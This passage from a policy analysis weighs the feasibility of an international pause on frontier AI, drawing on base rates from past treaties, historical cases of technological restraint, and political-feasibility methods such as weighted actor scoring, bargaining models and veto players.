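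| Regime | First proposed | Signed or adopted | In force | Main powers joined? | Aim achieved by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1920 | 1922 | 1923 | Yes | Partly: curbed battleship building until Japan left in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1968 | 1970 | Yes, China only in 1992 | Mostly: nine states have nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1972 | 1975 | Yes | No: the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme |
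| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1993 | 1997 | Yes | Mostly: members destroyed declared stockpiles, but Syria used such weapons after joining |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983 | 1987 | 1989 | Yes | Yes |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1954 | 1996 | Never | No | Partly: few tests since, but no binding ban |
| Landmine ban | 1992 | 1997 | 1999 | No | Partly: large stockpiles destroyed, but five European members have left |
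| New START | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | Yes | Yes, for its term: both sides met the limits by 2018; lapsed in 2026 |
| High Seas Treaty | about 2006 | 2023 | 2026 | No, the United States and Russia are outside | Too early |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 2020 | 2025 | No | No, not yet open for signature | Too early |
| Plastics treaty | 2022 | No | No | No | No agreed text |
| Shipping carbon rules | 2021 | No | No | No | Not adopted |

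The test ban has not entered into force because 44 named states must all ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. The High Seas Treaty, which allows for protected areas in waters outside any country's control, needed ratification by any 60 states. High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker* records the sixtieth on 19 September 2025, and the treaty entered into force 120 days later. A pause could use a similar rule to enter into force quickly, but it would then begin without the states that matter most. Requiring those states to ratify would give each of them a veto.

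### Where the recent agreements stand

The High Seas Treaty has advanced furthest. It reached 100 parties in September 2026 (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026), and Nigeria joined in November (allAfrica, *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN*, 2026). At their first conference, in January 2027, the parties will still have to agree on institutions and operating rules. The treaty is a success if the test is entry into force, but it has not yet had time to protect much ocean.

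The Pandemic Agreement is further behind, although members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. They postponed one annex, on how countries share dangerous pathogens and who receives the resulting vaccines and treatments, and the agreement cannot operate without it. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that African negotiators insist that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits must carry equal weight. The new target date for the annex is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). After that, 60 states will still have to ratify the agreement.

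Negotiators began work on the plastics treaty in 2022 and had two years to finish it, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). About 100 countries want the treaty to address growing plastic production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. The chair has drafted optional wording that would leave production out of the treaty, and talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

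The shipping rules came closer to adoption before they stalled. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, approved a draft that combined a fuel standard with a price on emissions. Member states postponed the adoption vote that October and did not hold it in December 2026 either (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The United States and Saudi Arabia oppose a mandatory carbon price, while the European Union and some Pacific states support one. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing the issue would complicate implementation later. States will negotiate a new text in April 2027, with entry into force planned for 2029. *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (Carbon Brief, 2026)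 reports that the new text is weaker than the 2025 version.

Large majorities have not been enough in either negotiation when the United States objected. Both chairs are now looking for a less ambitious text that more states can accept. An analyst might reasonably have counted the shipping rules as a success in the summer of 2025, and might also count a finished but weakened agreement as a success in 2029, though it would be a different agreement.

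Two older agreements have also expired or lost members. New START capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each. It could be extended only once, for five years, and the two governments did so in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the landmine ban, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. All five border Russia, and they left after coming to think they might need mines. A member of an AI pause could likewise be tempted to leave if it came to fear a rival's progress.

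### How long agreements take

Eight of the twelve regimes entered into force. They took roughly 2, 3, 6, 7, 7, 12, 20 and 29 years from first proposal to entry into force, with a median of seven. This median is too low because it leaves out the four regimes not in force. If none of those ever enters into force, the median for all twelve falls between 12 and 20 years.

In the slow cases, most of the delay came before signature. All eight agreements entered into force within five years of signing, but the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 25 years to negotiate and the High Seas Treaty took 17. A finished draft that the main governments support is therefore much closer to becoming law than an idea with broad public backing.

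The ten-year pause defined earlier would have to begin by the end of 2029, three years from now. Only the Washington Naval Treaty and New START went from proposal to entry into force that quickly. Both had few parties and dealt with weapons that the governments owned and could count. New START also followed decades of negotiation between the same two states, which had already worked out how to inspect each other's missiles. The United States and China have no comparable experience with AI data centres.

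### Success under three definitions

Ten of the twelve regimes (83 per cent) reached an adopted text, and the main powers joined six (50 per cent). Four (33 per cent) achieved their aim, if the two marked "mostly" count as successes and the three marked "partly" do not.

Ten of the twelve agreements were adopted, and the main powers joined six of those ten. Four of those six achieved their aim, and the other two are too recent to judge. No agreement without the main powers has fully achieved its aim. The largest proportional losses came after adoption, although press coverage tends to peak at adoption.

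The last rate depends heavily on how success is defined and which agreements are included. Counting partial successes raises it to seven of twelve, or 58 per cent. If success requires proof that the treaty caused the improvement, the Montreal Protocol becomes debatable and the rate may fall to 25 per cent. Replacing the three unfinished agreements with the Antarctic Treaty, the INF Treaty and the WTO would also raise the total to seven of twelve. Even if the twelve were a random sample, four successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 10 to 65 per cent.

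### Counting the proposals that failed

A list of well-known regimes favours success, because proposals that never became treaties are easy to forget. At least twelve others reached the stage at which a government formally proposed them or states held talks on them:

- a freeze on armaments, which Russia proposed at The Hague in 1899
- general arms reductions at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932–34
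- the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy
- Nikita Khrushchev's 1959 plan for general and complete disarmament
- Mikhail Gorbachev's 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000
- a binding forest convention, planned for the 1992 Earth Summit
- a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1993
- an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, which collapsed in 2001
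- the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, abandoned in 1998
- a UN treaty against human cloning, which ended as a non-binding declaration in 2005
- the ban on weapons in space that Russia and China drafted in 2008
- a binding climate treaty at Copenhagen in 2009

None of these produced the binding treaty its sponsors wanted. Adding them doubles the number of cases without adding a success, so every rate halves:

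| Definition of success | Twelve regimes | With twelve failed proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Text adopted | 10 of 12 (83%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Main powers joined | 6 of 12 (50%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Aim achieved | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |

Counting the failed proposals changes only the estimated chance of reaching an adopted text. Once a text is adopted, the chance that the main powers join is still six in ten. The column to start from therefore depends on how far a proposal has got. It is the column for the ten adopted texts if a treaty is awaiting ratification, and the column for all 24 cases if it has just entered formal talks.

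Nobody keeps a full register of failed proposals, and a longer search would certainly find more. If there were 36 failures instead of 12, the share of proposals that achieved their aim would fall from 17 per cent (4 of 24) to about 8 per cent (4 of 48). The total also depends on how serious a proposal must be to count. All 24 cases had at least a government sponsor or formal talks. A plan that exists only as an open letter or a research organisation's draft, like MIRI's, has neither yet, so 17 per cent is probably too high a starting rate for it.

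## What happened when states tried to restrain a powerful technology?

Base rates show how often ambitious agreements succeed, but not why some succeed and others fail. Five attempts to restrain a technology, made between 1946 and 1987, help explain this. In each, some people wanted restraint and others would have to give something up. The result depended heavily on what the second group got in return and on whether anyone could detect cheating.

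### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government offered to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the idea to scientists such as the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who in 1944 urged Churchill and Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union before the bomb was finished. After Hiroshima, fear of atomic war and a sense of crisis in world politics turned a scheme that would normally have looked naive into official policy.

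A State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published the most detailed version in March 1946. The committee considered inspections too weak on their own, so it proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself, from mining to making bomb material. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones in its territory.

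Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN that June, made its terms tougher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only later. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only leverage was the secrecy of its atomic research and of its uranium reserves, and that the plan required it to reveal both at the outset. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months, and it left each country to punish its own violators. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

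Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", because removing any one obstacle would not have been enough to prevent it. The United States could not rule out a secret Soviet bomb without sending inspectors throughout the Soviet Union, and Stalin saw such access as a threat in itself. After August 1945, he was also committed to building a bomb. Many American officials felt no urgency because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet bomb test, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, described the two countries' industries as an "oxcart-versus-automobile situation".

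Zaidi and Dafoe think that clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity between the two sides. Parity matters because unequal rivals give up different amounts at each stage of disarmament. The United States and China are much closer in AI than the superpowers were in atomic weapons in 1946, so a symmetrical bargain should be easier to design now.

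### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear powers later settled for the smaller aim of stopping the bomb from spreading. Both superpowers came to want this, and the Soviet Union was especially anxious to keep West Germany from getting the bomb. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals. All other members promise never to acquire one. In return, they may receive civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate disarmament.

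The two states that did most to write the treaty therefore gave up the least, while countries that could have built a bomb gave up the most. Many of these countries had American protection instead. Taiwan began secret weapons work in the late 1960s and South Korea in the 1970s, but both relied for their defence on the United States, which pressed them to stop. India, Pakistan and Israel had no comparable guarantee, and they built bombs and never joined the treaty.

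IAEA inspectors measure members' nuclear material to check it against what governments have declared, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. For two decades they looked mainly at declared sites. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret bomb programme that became known only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information, and many states have accepted it.

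Detecting a violation has not always been enough to stop it. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted, but it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors also need the host government's cooperation. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

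### Kennedy's forecast

The treaty's defenders often compare its record with a warning that predates it. President Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (March 1963) that he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the bomb. By 1975 there were about seven, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, and India, which had tested a device the year before. There are nine today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace institute's yearbook. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

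This comparison overstates the treaty's effect. Kennedy's figures described what might happen "unless we are successful" in talks on a nuclear test ban, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban less than five months later. He was also defending those talks to reporters, which gave him a reason to stress the worst outcomes. Some of the countries he had in mind might have decided against the bomb anyway.

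The NPT also did much less to restrain states that already had nuclear weapons. SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and most of these states deployed new weapon systems during 2025. The NPT is a precedent for a treaty that would keep latecomers out of frontier AI. A global pause would also require the leading states to stop, which the NPT has never achieved with nuclear-armed states.

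### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty banned them. The United States lost little by doing so, because germs act slowly and unpredictably on a battlefield and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Cheap biological weapons would mainly have helped weaker states. Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1971.

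The 1972 convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which became part of a weapons effort employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

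Former participants in the Soviet programme have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, Moscow had no good way to confirm that Nixon's decision was sincere. Inspectors might have struggled as well, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. The weapons' limited military value made the ban easy to sign, but the country with the largest programme violated it.

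### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, which gave American companies a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors. The American, Canadian and Nordic governments pushed for international cuts, but Britain and France, whose companies exported CFCs, resisted.

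In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year DuPont, the largest CFC producer, backed global limits. It expected to sell substitutes that would cost more than CFCs, so a ban that applied to everyone could benefit it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required members to cut the main CFCs by half by 1999, and governments later tightened this to a full phase-out. Poorer countries got extra time and, from 1990, money to cover their costs. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, which made it costly to stay out.

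Violations are unusually easy to detect because CFCs build up in the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

The critics mentioned earlier may be right that the original protocol mostly recorded cuts that producers were already willing to make. But that willingness depended partly on regulation. DuPont stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed once they seemed likely. A technology that lacks a substitute today may therefore get one if governments credibly threaten to restrict it.

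### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The shortest of the five attempts began with scientists, and governments joined later. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Berg's group worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread.

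There is no known violation of the moratorium, although nobody inspected the laboratories. Few groups could do the work, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have gained little without publishing the result, which would have revealed the violation to the colleagues who judged papers and grant applications. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made its own version of the rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

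The moratorium lasted only seven months, and researchers expected to resume their work. It also came before a biotechnology industry existed that could oppose it. Genentech, an early leader, was founded in 1976. The moratorium did not restrain the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was then preparing to use the same genetic techniques. It is a useful precedent for a brief pause while experts agree on safety rules, but a weak one for a ten-year halt to an established industry.

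### Two surveys of restraint

Five famous cases can't show how common restraint is. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, held back from it or abandoned it after developing it. They include decisions by a single actor, coordinated agreements and restraint imposed from outside. Maas has rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the lesson might transfer to advanced AI, but he calls the ratings subjective and says many cases need much more investigation.

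Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a selection of technologies that states abandoned or never built. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The causes range from cost to infighting between departments. Maas finds only a few cases in which restraint reflected real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

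He thinks the list may be an undercount, because cancelled projects often leave few records while failed arms control is easy to remember. That is plausible, but nobody has counted the technologies that people could have restrained and didn't, so the 160 cases are evidence that restraint happens but can't be turned into a base rate.

The research group AI Impacts used a narrower definition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would mainly affect others. Its researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then picked promising ones to study. They were looking for restraint, so their sample can't provide a success rate either. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed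 cases:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main source of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed early experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards applied strict standards |

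The estimates are rough. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) identifies several common causes. Social norms can outweigh large incentives, especially when enforceable rules support them. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, so they tend towards caution. Restrictions on using a technology can also slow its development. For example, countries that stopped building nuclear plants lost the chance to learn how to build them more cheaply.

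Korzekwa also finds that a few scientists can have a lot of influence while a field is young. Geoengineering research was nearly taboo until Paul Crutzen, a leading climate scientist, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. This also suggests that a research taboo is risky to rely on, since one respected scientist may be enough to end it.

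### Were the technologies worth having?

Giving up a technology that doesn't work or doesn't pay requires no restraint. Maas's essay suggests that electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. In a comment on the essay, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel called this deeply implausible and pointed to weak batteries, noting that battery energy density grew about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Maas had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that people too readily assume an abandoned technology was never viable. Each case has to be settled separately by asking whether the technology worked, whether the actor that gave it up would have kept the gains, and whether something cheaper did the same job.

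Many of the examples in the essay fail this test. Nuclear-powered aircraft added little once missiles and ordinary bombers could reach the same targets. Radioactive dust was of limited use to a country with atomic bombs. Mechanised sawmills came late to England because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, not because of caution.

The AI Impacts cases are stronger evidence, though Korzekwa's main doubt is that whoever held back might not have gained the technology's value anyway. It is not obvious that Pfizer would have earned more by finishing its vaccine a month or two earlier, since demand would have lasted. Cooling the planet would benefit everyone, so each country has a reason to let another one pay, and Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has done it yet. The opposition to small, cheap experiments is better evidence of restraint in that case.

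Nuclear power is the clearest test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that even under lighter regulation, electricity from new US reactors would cost about as much as power from natural gas, which supports the objection. But US reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, largely because safety rules became stricter, so restraint helped make the technology uneconomic.

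The German case avoids this difficulty because Germany closed plants that were already built and running. Closing half of them raised operating costs by about $1.6 billion a year and caused an estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The savings from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents came to about $0.2 billion a year. Germany gave up a working technology, but it could replace the electricity with other sources, and France continued to get most of its power from reactors.

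Of the five historical cases, non-proliferation best answers the objection. Nuclear weapons worked, and South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes while still facing dangerous neighbours. CFCs were profitable, but their makers had replacements in sight. Biological weapons were worth little to the United States because it had nuclear ones. The recombinant DNA experiments turned out to be extremely valuable, but scientists had to forgo them only for months. The Baruch Plan restrained nobody, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

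### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares the five cases with frontier AI. Its entries are judgements, and five cases are too few to show which feature matters most.

| Case | Concentrated suppliers | Substitutes | Visible violations | Military value | Commercial value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | None | Partly | Very high | Unclear | Failed |
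| NPT | Yes | Alliances, for some | Partly | Very high | None for bombs | Mostly worked |
| Biological weapons | No | Nuclear weapons, for some | Rarely | Limited | None for weapons | Large-scale cheating |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low | Substantial | Worked |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Other experiments | Mostly | Unclear | Low at the time | Worked briefly |
| Frontier AI | Yes, for chips | Partial | Partly | High | Very high | Undecided |

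AI scores well on *concentrated suppliers*, because so few firms make the most advanced chips. But the failure of the Baruch Plan shows that concentrated supply isn't sufficient for restraint. The supply of trained models is also less concentrated than that of chips, because a model is a file that people can copy, whereas a state that steals a bomb design still has to make the uranium or plutonium. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI has lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology and that more people already understand it.

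Frontier AI has *substitutes* for only some of its benefits. Existing models and specialised systems could provide many of the medical and scientific benefits that people expect from it, though they could not replace a strategic lead over a rival. South Korea could accept American protection instead of building a bomb, but neither the United States nor China has a stronger ally to rely on. Any substitute for that lead would have to come from the agreement itself, by giving each side confidence that the other had stopped too.

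The score for *visible violations* is also mixed, because large data centres are hard to hide but what happens inside them is harder to see. Korzekwa notes that the construction of a nuclear power plant soon becomes obvious, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. If inspectors cannot tell the difference, a pause would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention.

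AI's *military value* makes it hard to restrain. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, but they see no obvious level at which more capable AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage. Nuclear rivals can accept a cap more easily because each can decide it has enough weapons, a point AI rivals might never reach.

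AI's worst score is probably on *commercial value*. No company lost a market when South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons program, and DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs. Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more directly than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. One feature that seems to have helped past restraint, according to Verfassungsblog, is a long development path with no profitable products along the way. AI companies can sell each new model and use the money to build the next one.

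The standard for success may also be higher for AI. Korzekwa observes that two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. The NPT is considered mostly successful even though nine states have nuclear weapons, four of them outside the treaty. If one uncontrolled AI system could cause a global disaster, a pause with four holdouts would have failed.

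## How can one work out who would support or block a proposal?

Past cases suggest what makes restraint succeed, but they don't show who would have to agree to a new proposal, what those people want or how hard they would fight to get it. Political scientists have developed several methods for finding this out, ranging from a checklist to computer models of bargaining.

### Listing actors and constraints

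In *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, Dror (1969) wrote that an analyst should examine the main actors' capacities and intentions, public opinion, how actors affect one another, and the rules they work under. He suggested collecting this information with the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's anonymous answers, and then revise their own.

Arnold Meltsner turned a similar list into a procedure in a 1972 article, *Political Feasibility and Policy Analysis*. The analyst names the actors and works out each one's motives, beliefs and resources, such as money, votes or expertise. The analyst then identifies the sites where the actors will make the decision, because an actor can be strong at one site and weak at another. An American AI company with allies on a Senate committee may have no influence in Beijing. Finally, the analyst considers which exchanges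 could win over an opponent.

In *On the Notion of Political Feasibility* (1975), Giandomenico Majone complained that people used "politically infeasible" too loosely. He wanted analysts to translate any such judgement into specific constraints, which he sorted into limited political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute costs and benefits, and the institutional framework. For example, an analyst could replace "Washington would never accept it" with a claim that someone can check, such as "At least 34 senators would vote against the treaty".

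Current debate often fails Majone's test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. The first reason suggests a constraint, that China might not stop. The other two concern whether a pause would be desirable.

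An industry's size can also be a misleading guide to its political influence. Skodvin (2007), in *Exploring the notion of political feasibility in environmental policy*, points out that the groups a policy would burden have no vote on it. They can affect the outcome only if their interests are represented by a *pivotal* decision-maker, meaning one able to turn the decision. When Norway introduced a tax on carbon dioxide, energy-intensive industries on the mainland won an exemption, but the offshore oil sector, which mattered much more to the economy, had to accept a rising tax during the 1990s. Nvidia's market value is therefore weaker evidence of its influence than its access to the White House. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reports that in September 2026 President Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Huang was on stage.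 Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that Amodei's proposal "won't stop our progress".

### Scoring the actors

The simplest way to turn such a list into a forecast is to give each actor three numbers. Its *position* (x) is the outcome it wants, measured on a scale. Its *capability* (c) is how much it could affect the decision if it used all its influence. Its *salience* (s), from 0 to 1, is how much of that influence it would actually spend on this issue. The forecast is a weighted mean:

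forecast = Σcsx / Σcs

The analyst forecasts the outcome by averaging the actors' positions, weighting each by the actor's capability times its salience (how much the actor cares about the issue), so a powerful actor that doesn't care about the issue has no effect on the forecast.

A recent proposal provides a convenient scale. Amodei wants the law to limit how quickly AI can improve itself, by making companies wait before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, reports that Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days and that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law. Suppose the question is how long a wait the United States and China would agree to impose on their developers, from 0 to 90 days. All the numbers in this table are invented:

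| Actor | Position (days) | Capability | Salience | c × s | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 10 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 29% |
| Chinese leadership | 15 | 90 | 0.7 | 63 | 23% |
| Labs that favour a limit | 75 | 40 | 0.9 | 36 | 13% |
| Chip makers | 0 | 40 | 0.8 | 32 | 12% |
| Other leading labs | 15 | 40 | 0.7 | 28 | 10% |
| Congress | 45 | 60 | 0.4 | 24 | 9% |
| American public | 80 | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 4% |

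The products of all three numbers add up to 6,745 and the weights add up to 273, so the forecast is 6,745 / 273, or about 25 days.

Public statements are only a rough guide to actors' positions. Trump wrote in September that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the country needed, which suggests a position near zero. The White House has since taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, so its position in the table is 10 days. China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering", but Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant whom Forlini quotes, said Xi Jinping wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models.

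The labs take up two rows because they disagree with each other, but there are also disagreements within companies. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI if necessary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that "we may have to pace" development, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026), while Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said survival depended on slowing down. An analyst should split an actor into separate rows when its factions want different outcomes and can act separately, so employees who could resign together might need their own row.

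Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change | New forecast (days) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| White House position rises from 10 to 60 days | 39.4 | +14.7 |
| Chinese position rises from 15 to 60 days | 35.1 | +10.4 |
| Public salience rises from 0.2 to 0.6 | 28.5 | +3.8 |
| Chip makers' salience falls from 0.8 to 0.2 | 27.1 | +2.4 |
| Public position rises from 80 to 90 days | 25.1 | +0.4 |
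| Salience for labs that favour a limit falls from 0.9 to 0.3 | 19.9 | −4.8 |

The forecast depends most on the White House's position, so an analyst with time for one more interview should use it to learn about that position. Making the public care more about the issue changes the forecast about ten times as much as making it favour a longer wait. Most voters in the example already want a long wait, so a campaign gains little by persuading them to want a slightly longer one. Compensation might reduce chip makers' resistance. Skodvin notes that economists have suggested this for industries facing pollution taxes.

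Underdal (1991) observes that feasibility analysis normally takes institutions, preferences and resources as given. The scores therefore apply to a single point in time, and several actors changed their positions in 2026 alone.

### A model of bargaining

The weighted mean doesn't represent negotiation. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, an American political scientist, has developed a model since the early 1980s that uses the same three inputs but lets actors put pressure on one another. It proceeds in rounds:

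1. The model compares the actors in pairs and calculates whether each would gain by pressing the other to move.
2. The other actors back whichever side is closer to their own position, with a weight that depends on their capability and salience.
3. An actor facing several credible challenges gives in to the one that requires the smallest move.
4. The positions change and another round begins, until further pressure would gain nobody much.

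The forecast is usually the weighted median, the position that leaves no more than half the total weight on either side. In the example, the weighted median before any bargaining is 15 days. The mean is ten days higher because some labs and the public want a much longer wait than everyone else. Using the mean instead of the median would therefore change the forecast as much as a large shift in China's position does.

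Supporters of the model often say it is 90 per cent accurate. The figure comes largely from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who described the agency's experience with it in the 1990s. Feder also found that the agency's conventional analyses were often right, but the model was more precise, hitting the "bull's eye" about twice as often. One public success is Bueno de Mesquita's forecast, published in 1984, that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would emerge as Iran's leaders after Ayatollah Khomeini, as they did in 1989.

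The 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. If informed observers would have got 85 per cent right, the model added little. Many of the forecasts were for governments and private clients, so outsiders cannot check the full record. The model's inputs also come from interviews with experts, whose knowledge may account for much of its accuracy.

### The test on European Union decisions

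Robert Thomson and colleagues published a fairer comparison in *The European Union Decides* (2006). They interviewed more than a hundred experts about 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals. For each issue, the experts placed each government, the European Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 and estimated how much each cared about it. Several teams then applied different models to the same data and compared the results with what the EU had decided.

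A simple average weighted by power and salience was among the most accurate methods, and models that followed the formal legislative procedure step by step generally did worse. The additional steps in Bueno de Mesquita's model brought no clear benefit. Even the best methods missed by roughly 20 points on average. Bueno de Mesquita published a revised model in 2011 and reported that it performed better on the same decisions.

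An analyst with limited time should therefore improve the estimates of positions and salience before building a more elaborate model. But the result may not apply to an AI agreement. EU governments negotiate with one another constantly and usually consider failure damaging, so they tend to settle on a compromise that takes everyone into account. If Washington and Beijing fail to agree on a waiting period, developers carry on as before, which suits several of the actors in the table. The 25-day forecast is at best an estimate of what a deal would contain, not of how likely the parties are to reach one.

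### Who can say no?

A *veto player* is an actor whose consent is necessary for a change. George Tsebelis, who developed the idea in his 2002 book *Veto Players*, uses the term *winset* for the set of outcomes that every veto player would prefer to the status quo. The winset tends to shrink as veto players become more numerous or their preferences move further apart, and if it is empty, the status quo remains.

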